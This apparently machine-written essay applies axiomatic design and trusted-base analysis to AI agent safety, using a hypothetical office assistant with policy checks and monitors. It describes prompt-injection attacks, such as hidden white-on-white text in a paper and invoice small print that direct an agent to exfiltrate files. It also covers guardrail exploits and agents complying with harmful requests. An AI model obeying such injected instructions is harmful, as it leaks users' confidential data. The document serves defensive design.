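# Designing AI systems so that each safety requirement depends on its own component

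## Safety requirements and components in an AI system

A compound AI system consists of one or more AI models, the ordinary software that runs them, the tools that software can use, and the checks and human approvals around them. A chat service with a content filter is a simple example. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), an agenda for AI safety research, also distinguishes a model, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which adds the other parts people need to use the model.

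A safety requirement specifies something the whole system must not do, or may do only under stated conditions. Engineers in older fields often give such a requirement its own component. For example, a lift has a mechanical brake that grips the rails when the car falls too fast, regardless of what the motor and its electronics are doing. An inspector can test the brake without understanding the electronics. Axiomatic design, a theory of engineering design, turns this practice into a general rule.

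Whether the habit carries over to AI depends on two questions. The first is whether builders can arrange an AI system so that each safety requirement depends on its own small component, meaning a part that they can specify, change and check by itself. The second is whether this arrangement makes the system easier to verify, meaning to show by evidence or proof that it meets its requirements. A yes to the first question does not settle the second, because a builder might separate the components cleanly and still find one of them as hard to check as the original system.

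### The agent loop

AI agents raise the question most sharply because they carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement. An agent is built around a large language model, which only takes in text and produces more text. When an agent opens a file or sends a message, ordinary software around the model performs the action. This software is called the scaffold, though some developers call it the harness.

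*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold and the model work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the environment (such as the current folder) and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one.

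A tool call has no effect until the scaffold acts on it, so builders can place a check before that step. The check may be a policy engine, which is ordinary code that allows or refuses a proposed action by fixed rules, or a learned monitor, which is a second trained model that judges the text or actions of the first. Alternatively, the scaffold may pause for a person to decide. Builders can also run tools inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks the tools can reach.

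The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) identifies five boundaries where such barriers can be placed. Four separate the agent from its user, its tools, the environment where its code executes, and other agents. The fifth separates the whole system from the outside world. It helps to check which boundary a given barrier covers. For example, the Codex sandbox that Bolin describes applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and need their own guardrails, so "the agent runs in a sandbox" would be true only of the shell tool.

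It is also not always obvious which part produced a given behaviour. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) treats an agent as a software system whose behaviour comes from the interaction of model, control logic, stored state and tools. It reports that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that the agent missed easily found information. The developers could not tell whether bad queries, bad choice of sources or failing tools caused this until they added detailed tracing.

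### An office assistant with four requirements

Suppose a firm sets up an agent as an office assistant. It reads mail and files, sends mail and pays invoices. The firm has four safety requirements:

- **R1.** Outside text must not choose the assistant's actions.
- **R2.** Confidential content reaches only permitted recipients.
- **R3.** The assistant makes no payment above $500 without human approval.
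- **R4.** The assistant gives no instructions for serious harm.

These requirements need very different checks. A few lines of code can check R3 by comparing an amount with a record of approval. R2 requires a record of where content came from and who may see it, and that record has to persist when the assistant paraphrases a document. Checking R4 requires judging what the text means, because a list of forbidden words would block a chemistry textbook and let through a carefully worded recipe.

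R1 needs the most careful wording because the assistant cannot simply ignore outside text. When an invoice arrives by mail, for example, the assistant has to take the amount and account number from it. R1 lets the assistant use outside text to fill in the details of an action the user asked for, but that text must not determine which actions it takes, such as whether it pays, forwards or deletes something.

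The main threat to R1 is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text from outside data as an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers. An attacker wrote one of them and hid instructions in it, in white letters on a white background, to read sensitive files and send them out before finishing the summary. The agent reads the text that a human would miss, and may act on it. For the office assistant, the attack might be an invoice whose small print contains an instruction to forward last quarter's contracts to a stranger. Such attacks are possible because the scaffold joins trusted instructions, the user's request and fetched documents into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model works on), and the model processes all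 of them in the same way. Markers that attribute a passage to the system or the user are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them. Databases had a similar weakness in the 1990s, when attackers typed commands into fields meant for data and the database ran them. The fix was to send commands and data through separate channels.

Bhattarai and Vu name three conditions that are dangerous in combination: the agent takes in untrusted input, can read private data, and can act on the outside world. The office assistant meets all three by design. The firm could weaken the attack by removing any one of them, but an assistant that cannot read mail from strangers or cannot open the firm's files would be much less useful.

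### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which have the form "this never happens", from liveness properties, which have the form "this eventually happens". The distinction affects what any check can achieve. Safety in this technical sense need not involve harm, so "the program never prints a blank page" is a safety property.

Formally, a run of the system is a sequence of events, possibly endless, and a property is the set of runs that it permits. For a safety property, every forbidden run has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. If the assistant pays $800 without approval, the log up to that moment already shows a breach of R3, and nothing the assistant does afterwards can undo it. "The assistant eventually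 pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property, because the assistant might still pay an invoice however long it has waited, so no finite log can show a breach. With a thirty-day deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property, because the log on day thirty-one shows whether the assistant paid in time.

R3 is already a safety property. R2 and R4 become safety properties once someone specifies which content is confidential, who may receive it, and what counts as serious harm. R1 is harder to classify because a log may show that the assistant read a letter and then sent a file, but not whether the letter caused that action. Finding out would require comparing the run with another in which the letter had different contents. Designers can avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter requirement that can be checked from a single log, for instance that the assistant takes only the kinds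 of action the user requested before it opened the letter.

An assistant that is switched off satisfies all four requirements. A component that can only refuse actions can uphold a safety property, but it cannot complete a task such as paying an invoice. Anyone who claims that a set of checks makes an agent safe should therefore also give a figure for how much legitimate work the checks allow.

### One trained model for every requirement

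Instead of using separate components, a firm can rely on the model itself. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions in documents, and the firm writes its own rules about payments and confidentiality into the prompt. Training can address requirements, such as R4, that nobody can reduce to fixed rules, and it can cover situations that nobody thought to write down.

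In tests for *Parallax* (2026), which argues for checks outside the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful agent request through their training alone. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied with harmful requests. The experimenters then assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model's reasoning. Rules in the prompt give no protection in that case, because they work only through that reasoning. The external check blocked 98.9% of attacks in its default setting, with no false alarms. Its strictest setting blocked all of them but added delay and refused some legitimate actions.

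The perfect refusal score is reassuring mainly for R4, because the actions that R1 to R3 forbid often look innocent. Sending a contract to an outside address is routine if the address belongs to the client's lawyer and a breach otherwise, but the text of the request may be the same in both cases. Bhattarai and Vu argue more generally that authorisation is a property of the setting in which the agent works, so the model cannot determine it from the text it is given.

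Bhattarai and Vu also make a stronger claim, that no amount of training can guarantee the separation of commands from data. If a system decides what counts as a command from content alone, an attacker who writes some of that content can in principle produce text that passes for a command. The argument is sound, but it shows only that an attack's chance of success is above zero. A learned defence that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with the theorem and would satisfy most firms. Bhattarai and Vu say that the result does not mean every deployment will be successfully attacked.

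The practical case against relying on the model depends on how often models fail. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a public competition that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems. They add that developers have made attacks take much more effort. They also report that a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot, and they conclude that an agent's safety depends on its prompts, tools and environment as well as its model.

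The difficulty of verifying a model is a further reason to look beyond it. One set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produces all of a model's behaviour, so a developer who retrains it to do better on R4 cannot assume that earlier test results for R1 still hold. Ge and colleagues describe this problem more generally, as a change to a prompt, a model or an interface that disturbs behaviour the developers had already accepted. Many firms cannot retrain the model anyway. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, sets training methods aside partly because agent builders often lack access to the weights.

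A policy engine in front of the payment tool can enforce R3. If every payment has to pass through the engine, and neither the model nor anyone who writes to it can alter the engine or forge an approval, then the model is no longer part of the trusted base for R3, the set of components that must work for that requirement to hold. The firm can then replace the model without repeating its work on R3.

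R4 cannot be handled as easily. Bhattarai and Vu concede that their proposed boundaries stop forbidden actions but do not prevent harm through permitted ones. For example, a user with permission to send mail can still send harmful content. Preventing this requires judging what the text means, and in an automated system a trained model will usually have to do that again. The answer to the first half of the question may well differ for each requirement.

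### Where the idea entered AI

AI safety researchers usually trace the idea to Eric Drexler's open agency model of 2022. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk had imagined a single powerful agent with its own goals and hidden plans. Drexler proposed dividing the work among roles. Generative models produce many alternative plans on request, independent critics compare them and help people choose, and task-bound agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. Plans pass from one role to the next in a form people can inspect. Drexler accepted that a single agent is fine for narrow tasks such as driving a car. He meant the model for undertakings like building a factory, where human organisations already separate planning, execution and auditing.

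Drexler said that the scheme describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so one large model could fill every role. This makes the scheme easy to adopt, but a proposer and its critic may then have the same blind spots. The ordinary agent loop goes against the scheme because a single model plans, chooses and directs each step.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published by David Dalrymple (davidad) in December 2022, turned the model into a far more ambitious design. It separates planning from acting, and both from learning a model of the world and finding out what people want. A formally verified checker would then put bounds on how a plan performs against the world model. Powerful AI could help the checker search, but only in ways that affect its speed, not its correctness. As with the payment check, but on a much larger scale, the hope is that a capable but untrusted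 component can do the hard work while the guarantee depends on a small component that people can verify.

By March 2024 Dalrymple considered the draft largely out of date and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British government's research funding agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to fund specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. The money would instead go into the tools themselves, a kit for mathematical assurance of software, hardware and multi-agent systems. A formally verified firewall was the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

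Meanwhile, the general idea had reached the mainstream research agenda. In a document that came out of a 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, Tegmark and colleagues list "compositional verification" among the approaches to guaranteed safety. They mean methods for building systems from smaller verified components, with a chain of verification that starts at the hardware. They note that guarantees may cover only some modules of a system. Casper and Mindermann keep compositional verification in the 2026 edition, but judge that current methods for this kind of quantitative assurance are neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems.

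## The design matrix: recording which requirements depend on which components

Verifying a system one component at a time requires a record of which requirements each component can affect. In axiomatic design, this record is a table called the design matrix. Nam Suh, a mechanical engineer at MIT, developed axiomatic design in the mid-1970s by looking for features that successful designs had in common.

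### Suh's equation

Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, separates what a design must achieve from how it achieves it. The functional requirements (FRs) are the smallest set of independent goals that describes what the design is for. The design parameters (DPs) are the things a designer can choose in order to meet those goals, such as the thickness of a wall or the opening of a valve. One equation links the two lists:

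{FR} = [A]{DP}

Here [A] is the design matrix, with a row for each requirement and a column for each parameter. With two of each, the equation stands for:

FR1 = A11 × DP1 + A12 × DP2

FR2 = A21 × DP1 + A22 × DP2

Each entry measures how strongly one requirement responds to one parameter, so A12 is the change in FR1 for each unit of change in DP2. In many designs the response varies with the settings, so the entries are functions instead of fixed numbers. Designers rarely know the values early on, so they write X where a parameter has an effect large enough to matter and 0 elsewhere.

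Suh's Independence Axiom requires designers to keep the functional requirements independent of one another, and the shape of the matrix shows whether they have done so. If the Xs lie only on the diagonal, each requirement has its own parameter and the design is uncoupled. If every entry on one side of the diagonal is 0, the matrix is triangular and the design is decoupled. A designer can still meet the requirements of a decoupled design one at a time, but only in a certain order. Every other design is coupled, and Suh considers it unacceptable. A design with fewer parameters than requirements is either coupled or unable to meet its requirements.

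Suh's historical example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine pushed its piston out with steam, then cooled the same cylinder to condense the steam and pull the piston back. Each stroke had to undo the heating or cooling of the one before, so pushing the piston out and pulling it back each depended on both heating and cooling. In 1769 James Watt added a separate vessel for condensing the steam, so the cylinder could stay hot.

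Suh calls the rule an axiom because it has no counter-examples. That is a strong claim for a generalisation from designs that Suh had already judged good. In the MIT lecture slides *Requirements Driven Systems Design*, Van Eikema Hommes (2010) asks students whether the axioms are too good to be true, and whether interactions are really so bad when they are what makes a system great. The matrix is useful even to someone who doubts the axiom, because it records dependence whether or not dependence is a fault.

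### The two-handle tap

Teachers of axiomatic design usually start with a water tap. Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017), in *The Faucet Reloaded*, give the standard version, in which the user wants to control the flow and the temperature, and the tap has one valve for hot water and one for cold. Each valve affects both:

| | Hot valve | Cold valve |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | X | X |
| Temperature | X | X |

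Suppose the hot water is at 60°C, the cold is at 10°C, and 3 litres a minute come from each valve. The user gets 6 litres a minute at 35°C. To reach 40°C with the hot valve alone, the user must open it to 4.5 litres a minute, which raises the total flow to 7.5. Getting 40°C at the original flow takes 3.6 litres a minute of hot water and 2.4 of cold, so the user has to adjust both valves.

A lever tap is supposed to fix this. The user lifts the lever to set the flow and turns it to set the temperature, so the matrix looks diagonal judging by the handle alone. Foley tested the lever tap in his own kitchen in Iceland, where hot water arrives at about twice the pressure of cold. With the lever at its middle temperature mark, the water came out at 30.5°C at low flow, 37.4°C at medium flow and 41.0°C at full flow, so the entry for the effect of lift on temperature should not have been 0. The temperature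 also jumped from 37°C to about 51°C when the dishwasher started.

Foley and colleagues measured temperature but not flow, so their figures show that lifting the lever changes the temperature and leave open whether turning it changes the flow. If turning has no such effect, the tap is decoupled:

| | Lift | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | X | 0 |
| Temperature | X | X |

The user of this tap should set the flow first. Turning the lever afterwards corrects the temperature but doesn't change the flow, so each setting needs only one adjustment. Someone who sets the temperature first, with the tap at a trickle, may settle on a comfortable 30.5°C, then open the tap fully and get 41°C. Larger triangular matrices work the same way. The designer sets the first parameter to meet the first requirement, then the second parameter to meet the second requirement, and so on, and no later step affects a requirement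 already met. Suh adds that the designer need not know how strongly the early parameters affect the later requirements, as long as each later parameter has the dominant effect on its own requirement. Designers who don't notice that a design is decoupled, and adjust its parameters in any order, may conclude that it does not work.

A coupled design has no such order, but the designer may still be able to meet the requirements by adjusting the parameters over several rounds. Van Eikema Hommes gives a numerical example in which each parameter affects its own requirement with a strength of 0.75 or 0.9 and the other requirement with a strength of 0.2. The error shrinks to about a quarter of its size each round if the designer uses each parameter to correct the requirement it mainly affects, but grows about fourfold if the designer swaps the assignments.

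Foley and colleagues also tested a thermostatic mixer, which senses the water temperature and adjusts the mixture automatically. Average temperatures stayed between 44.4°C and 44.8°C at every flow setting, and near 44°C when someone flushed the toilet. They conclude that the mixer lets the user control flow and temperature independently. The readings support this at medium and full flow, but at low flow their standard deviation was almost 8 degrees, which is poor for a device that people buy to avoid scalding.

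### Whether a coupled design can meet its requirements

Requirements can be met even when the design matrix is coupled, as when people use a two-handle tap to fill a basin at the temperature they want. Oh (2018), in *Hubcap and ignition switch designs*, explains why with a mathematical test that uses the Jacobian determinant, a single number computed from the entries of the design matrix. For two requirements and two parameters, it is A11 × A22 − A12 × A21.

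Oh calls two requirements functionally dependent if one is a function of the other, so that fixing the first also fixes the second. By the chain rule, one row of the matrix is then a multiple of the other, and the determinant is zero. Oh also shows the converse, so the requirements are independent, and a designer can bring each to its own target, if and only if the determinant is not zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so every uncoupled or decoupled design has independent requirements. Oh presents this as support for Suh's axiom. But some full matrices also have nonzero determinants, so a diagonal or triangular matrix is sufficient for independence but not necessary.

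The two-handle tap is such a case. Let h and c be the flows of hot and cold water, and Th and Tc their temperatures. The total flow is Q = h + c, and the temperature of the mixture is T = (h × Th + c × Tc) / Q. Differentiating gives the entries:

| | Hot flow h | Cold flow c |
|---|---|---|
| Flow Q | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature T | c(Th − Tc) / Q² | −h(Th − Tc) / Q² |

The determinant is −(Th − Tc) / Q. While water is running, this is zero only if the hot and cold supplies have the same temperature, in which case no tap could control the temperature. Flow and temperature are therefore independent by Oh's test, even though Suh would reject this tap.

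In the 1980s, Oh worked on a General Motors hubcap that failed the test. It had to stay on over potholes and come off easily when a driver changed a tyre. Sprung clips held it in place. Both requirements depended on the same force, the stiffness of the clips multiplied by their deflection, so the determinant is zero for every choice of clip. A quarter of the hubcaps fell off, and some drivers complained that they could not remove theirs.

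Oh finds the same mistake in the ignition switch that General Motors recalled in 2014. The key turned a disc with two notches, one for "run" and one for "accessory", the position in which the engine is off. A spring pressed a plunger into the notch, and turning the key forced the plunger over the hump between them. The notches were equally deep, so leaving "run" took as much energy as leaving "accessory". Heavy key chains pulled some switches out of "run" while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags, power steering and power brakes. In 2006 engineers changed the spring and plunger, which made the key harder to dislodge from "run" but also harder to turn back. Oh suggests a disc with notches of unequal depth, which gives the designer a separate parameter for each direction.

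Under Oh's test, a non-zero determinant means that some combination of settings meets every requirement. Suh's matrix shows whether the designer can change one setting without disturbing the other requirements, which is the property that matters for verification. Anyone who adjusts the hot valve has to check both flow and temperature again, even if the determinant is non-zero.

A single trained model is much like the tap. It has billions of adjustable weights, and its failure rates on R1 to R4 are unlikely to always change together as the hubcap's two forces did. Oh's test therefore gives little reason to think that one model cannot meet all four requirements. But retraining the model for one requirement still means repeating the tests for the others.

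### Functions and physical parts

Oh's improved disc is still one piece of metal. Suh complains that people often misread the Independence Axiom as requiring a separate physical part for each function. An aluminium drinks can is a counter-example. According to an expert at a can manufacturer, it has 12 functional requirements, including holding pressure, surviving a fall, stacking, opening easily and taking printing. The can has only three pieces, the body, the lid and the tab, and its 12 design parameters are mostly features of its shape, such as the wall thickness, the curve of the base and the narrowing at the top. Suh even recommends combining features in one part whenever the functions stay independent.

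Software engineers especially need this warning because they use the word "coupling" for something else. Textbooks since the 1970s have defined it as the degree to which program modules are connected, so that a change in one forces a change in another (Homay 2025, *Complexity and Coupling*). Homay argues that coupling in Suh's sense lies in the functions. Two modules that exchange a lot of data can therefore still serve their requirements separately, and a single short routine can couple two requirements.

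The firm could make the office assistant modular by splitting it into four agents, one each for mail, files, payments and chat. R2 would still depend on all four, because each agent would handle confidential content and could pass it on. But a single policy engine might contain both a list of permitted recipients and a payment limit. If the firm can edit the limit without affecting the list, R2 and R3 have separate components for this purpose, even though the list and the limit are in the same program.

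### A robot with an AI planner

In *Semantic Decoupling*, Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist (2010) applied the matrix to a robot that NASA wanted for inspecting and waterproofing the 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the space shuttle. An AI planner chose the robot's routes. A separate program turned the routes into motor commands, much as a scaffold carries out a model's tool calls, and handled most of the safety functions. A human operator could also drive the robot with a joystick.

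Navarro and colleagues were concerned about the problems caused by changing requirements late. They cite TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners. About four years after engineers had finished the original requirements and design, experts noticed that these did not properly cover a pilot who ignores the system's advice. The correction spread through the whole design and introduced subtle errors that took years to find. Navarro and colleagues use the term "semantic coupling" for the dependence among requirements that lets a change spread this way. They consider a completely uncoupled design "usually not practical" for a complex control system, so they aim instead for one in which engineers can limit the spread by making decisions in the right order. This corresponds to Suh's decoupled design.

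The robot's two ways of driving show what this looks like:

| | Mode-selection rule | Computer mode | Joystick mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner can drive the robot | X | X | 0 |
| The operator can drive the robot | X | 0 | X |

Both requirements depend on the rule that decides which mode the robot is in. Once engineers have settled that rule, the rest of the table is diagonal, and they can rewrite or remove the joystick mode without touching the computer mode. This works only if neither mode refers to the other. If they later change the rule, they have to review both modes again.

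Another part of the design was coupled because of the robot's hardware. Its laser scanner could take position readings only while the robot stood still, so the software had to take a reading before and after each leg of a route. These steps served both the requirement to follow the route and the requirement to keep track of position. Reorganising the code could not separate motion from position-finding. Navarro and colleagues suggest a different positioning device, but accept that its cost and availability would also influence the decision.

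The study analyzes one robot's specification and shows that engineers can build such matrices for real control software and use them to find problems. It does not measure whether later changes took less work.

### Functions and safety constraints

Suh distinguishes functional requirements from constraints, which set bounds on acceptable solutions and need not be independent of anything. Cost is the usual example, since almost every design decision affects it. Safety is harder to classify. Van Eikema Hommes asks students what kind of constraint it is but doesn't answer the question in the slides.

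In Navarro and colleagues' tables, an X in a function's row means that the component helps to carry out that function. An X in a safety constraint's row means that the component could break the constraint if badly designed. One constraint on the robot was that its base must move only when commanded. The start-up procedure, the computer mode and the joystick mode could all break this constraint, and no single component delivered it. Whenever engineers change a component with an X in such a row, they have to repeat the safety analysis. The ideal row for a constraint is therefore empty, because then nothing in the system can break it.

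A constraint gets its own component only when it prescribes a behaviour, and engineers then have to treat it as a function. For example, the robot's base also had to stop when commanded. To satisfy this constraint, the designers created a safety mode, in which the software stops the robot, prevents further movement, alerts the operator and starts recovery procedures. None of the robot's functional requirements called for this mode. Adding it also meant that the other two modes did not depend on the assumption that the motor controller can stop the robot within 0.2 seconds.

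The robot's stabiliser legs are an example of what happens without this step. With its arm extended, the robot was unstable unless the legs were down, but driving with the legs down could damage it. The software had to coordinate the wheels, legs and arm to prevent both problems, and the resulting matrix was coupled. As a first remedy, Navarro and colleagues propose an interlock that cuts the motor controller's power whenever the arm has power. Preventing the hazard would then depend much more on one simple switch, and less on several pieces of software working together.

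Reclassifying a functional requirement as a constraint can also simplify a design. Foley and colleagues point out that most people at a washbasin just want enough flow rather than a particular rate. If flow becomes a constraint, the two-handle tap has only one functional requirement left, temperature, and the user can open one valve far enough and adjust the other until the temperature is right.

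The matrix therefore depends on how someone lists the requirements. Suh says a hubcap very similar to Oh's has a single requirement, a holding force between 30 and 38 newtons, and reports that softer springs eliminated the problem. Oh counts two opposing requirements and describes the softer springs as a compromise with limited success. Homay (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into Axiomatic Design* that the axioms can be used to judge a design only after someone has settled the top-level requirements, and that they don't help anyone choose those requirements.

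### The matrix for the office assistant

All four of the firm's requirements are constraints in this sense. In an assistant without checks, every tool that sends anything out could break R2. To give each requirement its own component, the firm has to restate it as something that a component does:

- **R1.** Fix the permitted kinds of action from the user's request before the assistant opens any outside text.
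- **R2.** Block content from going to a recipient who may not see it.
- **R3.** Hold any payment above $500 until a person approves it.
- **R4.** Block output that gives instructions for serious harm.

If the firm relies on the model alone, the matrix has a single column:

| | Model and its prompt |
|---|---|
| R1 | X |
| R2 | X |
| R3 | X |
| R4 | X |

There are four requirements and only one thing that the firm can change by itself, so the design is coupled.

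Now suppose that the firm adds a shared execution layer, the part of the scaffold that receives every proposed action or message, sends it to the relevant checks and carries it out only if they allow it. This choice creates a requirement that did not exist before, namely that nothing reaches the outside world except through the layer. Homay calls such a requirement "derived", because it follows from the chosen solution and not from what the customer wanted. With this requirement as R0, the matrix is:

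| | Execution layer | Action list | Recipient check | Payment check | Harm monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | X | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | X | 0 | X | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | X | 0 | 0 | X | 0 |
| R4 | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | X |

The matrix is triangular, so the design is decoupled. It has the same structure as the robot's driving modes, with the execution layer in place of the mode-selection rule. The model has no column because the design assumes that the checks work whatever the model proposes. The firm still has to justify this assumption about the trusted base of each requirement.

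Suppose the firm lowers the payment limit from $500 to $200. In the one-model design, it edits the prompt. The model reads the whole prompt at once, so the edit could alter its behaviour on any of the four original requirements, and the firm has to recheck them all. In the second design, the firm changes a number in the payment check. That component has an X only in the row for R3, so the firm only has to recheck that requirement.

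A change to the execution layer, however, requires the firm to recheck R1 to R4 as well as R0. If the firm changed each of the five components once, it would need eight rechecks of the original requirements, one after changing each of the four checks and four after changing the layer. Five changes to either the single model or the layer would require 20. The firm therefore gains from the second design only if it can settle the layer early and rarely change it afterward. These figures also treat all rechecks as equal, though testing a harm monitor may take far more work than testing a payment limit.

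For the matrix to save rechecking, its zeros must also be correct. Bank payments usually carry a reference line, so a $5 payment could send an outsider a sentence from a confidential contract. If the recipient check covers only mail, such a payment goes through only the payment check, and the R2 row needs an X in the payment check's column. The firm would then have to recheck two requirements when it changes the payment limit. To justify a 0 there, the firm has to send payments through the recipient check as well and test that check with references that contain confidential text.

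## Trusted bases and what a separate component can enforce

To justify leaving the model out of the office assistant's design matrix, the firm has to identify each requirement's trusted base, which is the set of components that must work for the requirement to hold. In *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*, Kang and Jackson turn this idea into a method for designing and checking systems.

They include the parts that engineers build and also the parts of the surroundings that engineers have to accept, such as networks, operators and voters. Every part has a property that it ought to satisfy. For a built part this is its specification, and for a part of the surroundings it is whatever the engineers assume about it. Let M be the set of built parts, D the set of given parts and R the set of requirements. Let OK be the set of all parts that satisfy their properties and all requirements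 that hold. The usual argument that a system is dependable is then:

(D ∪ M) ⊆ OK ⇒ R ⊆ OK

In words, if every part works, every requirement holds. This gives no assurance once a single part has failed. Kang and Jackson replace it with a separate claim for each requirement r, where TB(r) is the trusted base of r:

for every r in R: TB(r) ⊆ OK ⇒ r ∈ OK

If every part in the trusted base TB(r) works, requirement r holds no matter what the other parts do. This claim can be wrong because the base omits a part that r depends on. A computer can look for this mistake by searching a model of the system for counterexamples. The base may also include a part that nobody has good reason to rely on, and finding that out takes tests, proofs or expert judgement.

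### The end-to-end check

Kang and Jackson's main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The sender's application reads the file from disk, splits it into packets and passes them to the network. The receiver's application collects the packets and writes the file to disk. The trusted base for a correct copy contains all five parts: two file systems, two applications and the network. Networks lose and corrupt data, so this base is weak.

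An end-to-end check makes a file transfer more reliable. The sender's application computes a hash, a short code that in practice differs whenever the file differs, and sends it with the file. The receiver's application writes the file to disk, reads it back, computes the hash again and reports a failure if the two hashes differ.

Kang and Jackson first proposed a base containing only the two applications. The Alloy Analyzer, a program that tries every case up to a chosen size, found a counterexample. If the sender's file system returns the wrong file, the sender's application hashes that file, and the hashes match at the other end. The sender's file system therefore has to be in the base. The Analyzer also found a case in which the network lost part of the file, but the receiver's file system misread its disk in exactly the way that restored the missing part. Kang and Jackson judged this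 too unlikely to matter and explicitly assumed that it does not happen.

The smaller trusted base guarantees a weaker requirement. In *Patterns for Building Dependable Systems with Trusted Bases*, Kang and Jackson (2010) describe the requirement changing from "Output OK" to "Output OK or failure detected". The new requirement still holds if the network is down all week and no file arrives. The check is also new software that someone has to verify, and repeated transfers over a bad network take time.

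Suppose the users also require that there are no false alarms, so a mismatch always means a failed transfer. The trusted base for this requirement again contains all five parts, because the network might deliver the file intact but corrupt the hash. Similarly, a small base may be enough to stop the office assistant from making forbidden payments, but the requirement that it pay legitimate invoices also depends on the model.

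### Two voting systems

Kang and Jackson also used this method to compare two voting systems. They considered the requirement that the final tally match the voters' choices, but not ballot secrecy. With ordinary optical scanning, the trusted base has four members: the desk that gives each voter one ballot, the voters, the scanner and the official who reports the result. The scanner is the weak point, because researchers had shown that existing models were vulnerable to attack and most ran software that the public could not inspect.

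The other system, Scantegrity, adds a receipt to each ballot. After the election, voters can enter the code on the receipt into a website to confirm that the count included their vote. A published table links codes to candidates, so anyone can compute a second tally and compare it with the scanner's. Scantegrity's trusted base consists of the desk, the voters, the software that computes the second tally and the auditor who compares the two tallies.

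This trusted base also has four members, but Kang and Jackson have more confidence in them. Anyone can write the tallying software or act as an auditor, and it is very unlikely that all the auditors would collude. These reasons are informal and don't rest on measured failure rates. Scantegrity also gives voters the new job of checking their receipts, and if none of them do, nobody will notice that the scanner dropped a ballot. Still, the comparison shows that counting components is a poor way to judge a trusted base. A base of two components could easily be worse than a base of five if one of the two is a language model.

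### The reference monitor

A component does not leave the trusted base just because a designer draws it outside. Something has to prevent it from interfering. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what such a barrier needs. The US Air Force had asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share a computer when any of them might write a hostile program. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It has to meet three conditions:

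- The programs that it checks cannot tamper with it.
- The system invokes it every time, with no way around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson describes a Honeywell computer that failed all of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the memory check while most of the operating system ran, which left a way around the check. If the operating system is itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it.

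A rule in the prompt cannot meet these conditions, because untrusted text in the same input can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. The check must also cover every path, and if the check is a second model, it still reads text that the agent controls.

*Kairos* (2026) applies the idea to a whole agent. It puts the model, the tools, the memory and every process they start into one isolated environment, and treats everything inside as possibly hostile. The trusted base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. *Kairos* states three guarantees that hold whatever the agent does: every effect that leaves the environment passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refused.

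For the office assistant, this is roughly R0, the requirement that nothing reaches the outside world except through the execution layer. The guarantees hold whatever the monitor decides, so a firm could verify R0 before writing any of the other checks. One exception is that an agent using a hosted model has to send data to the model's provider. *Kairos* treats this connection as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. A firm that does the same puts the provider in the trusted base for R2, its confidentiality requirement.

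### Separation kernels

The checks also need protection from one another. If the payment check and the recipient check share a machine, an error in the recipient check might corrupt the payment check, and R3's trusted base would then include both.

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) addressed a problem with secure kernels. Many builders at the time were using a kernel, the core of an operating system, to enforce a single security policy on the whole system, but ordinary jobs kept conflicting with the policy. For example, a program that managed a printer queue had to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing, but the policy did not let a highly classified program delete a less classified file. Builders gave such programs special permission to break the rules, which made them part of the trusted base along with the kernel. Nobody had a precise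 account of what to prove about the kernel and these programs together.

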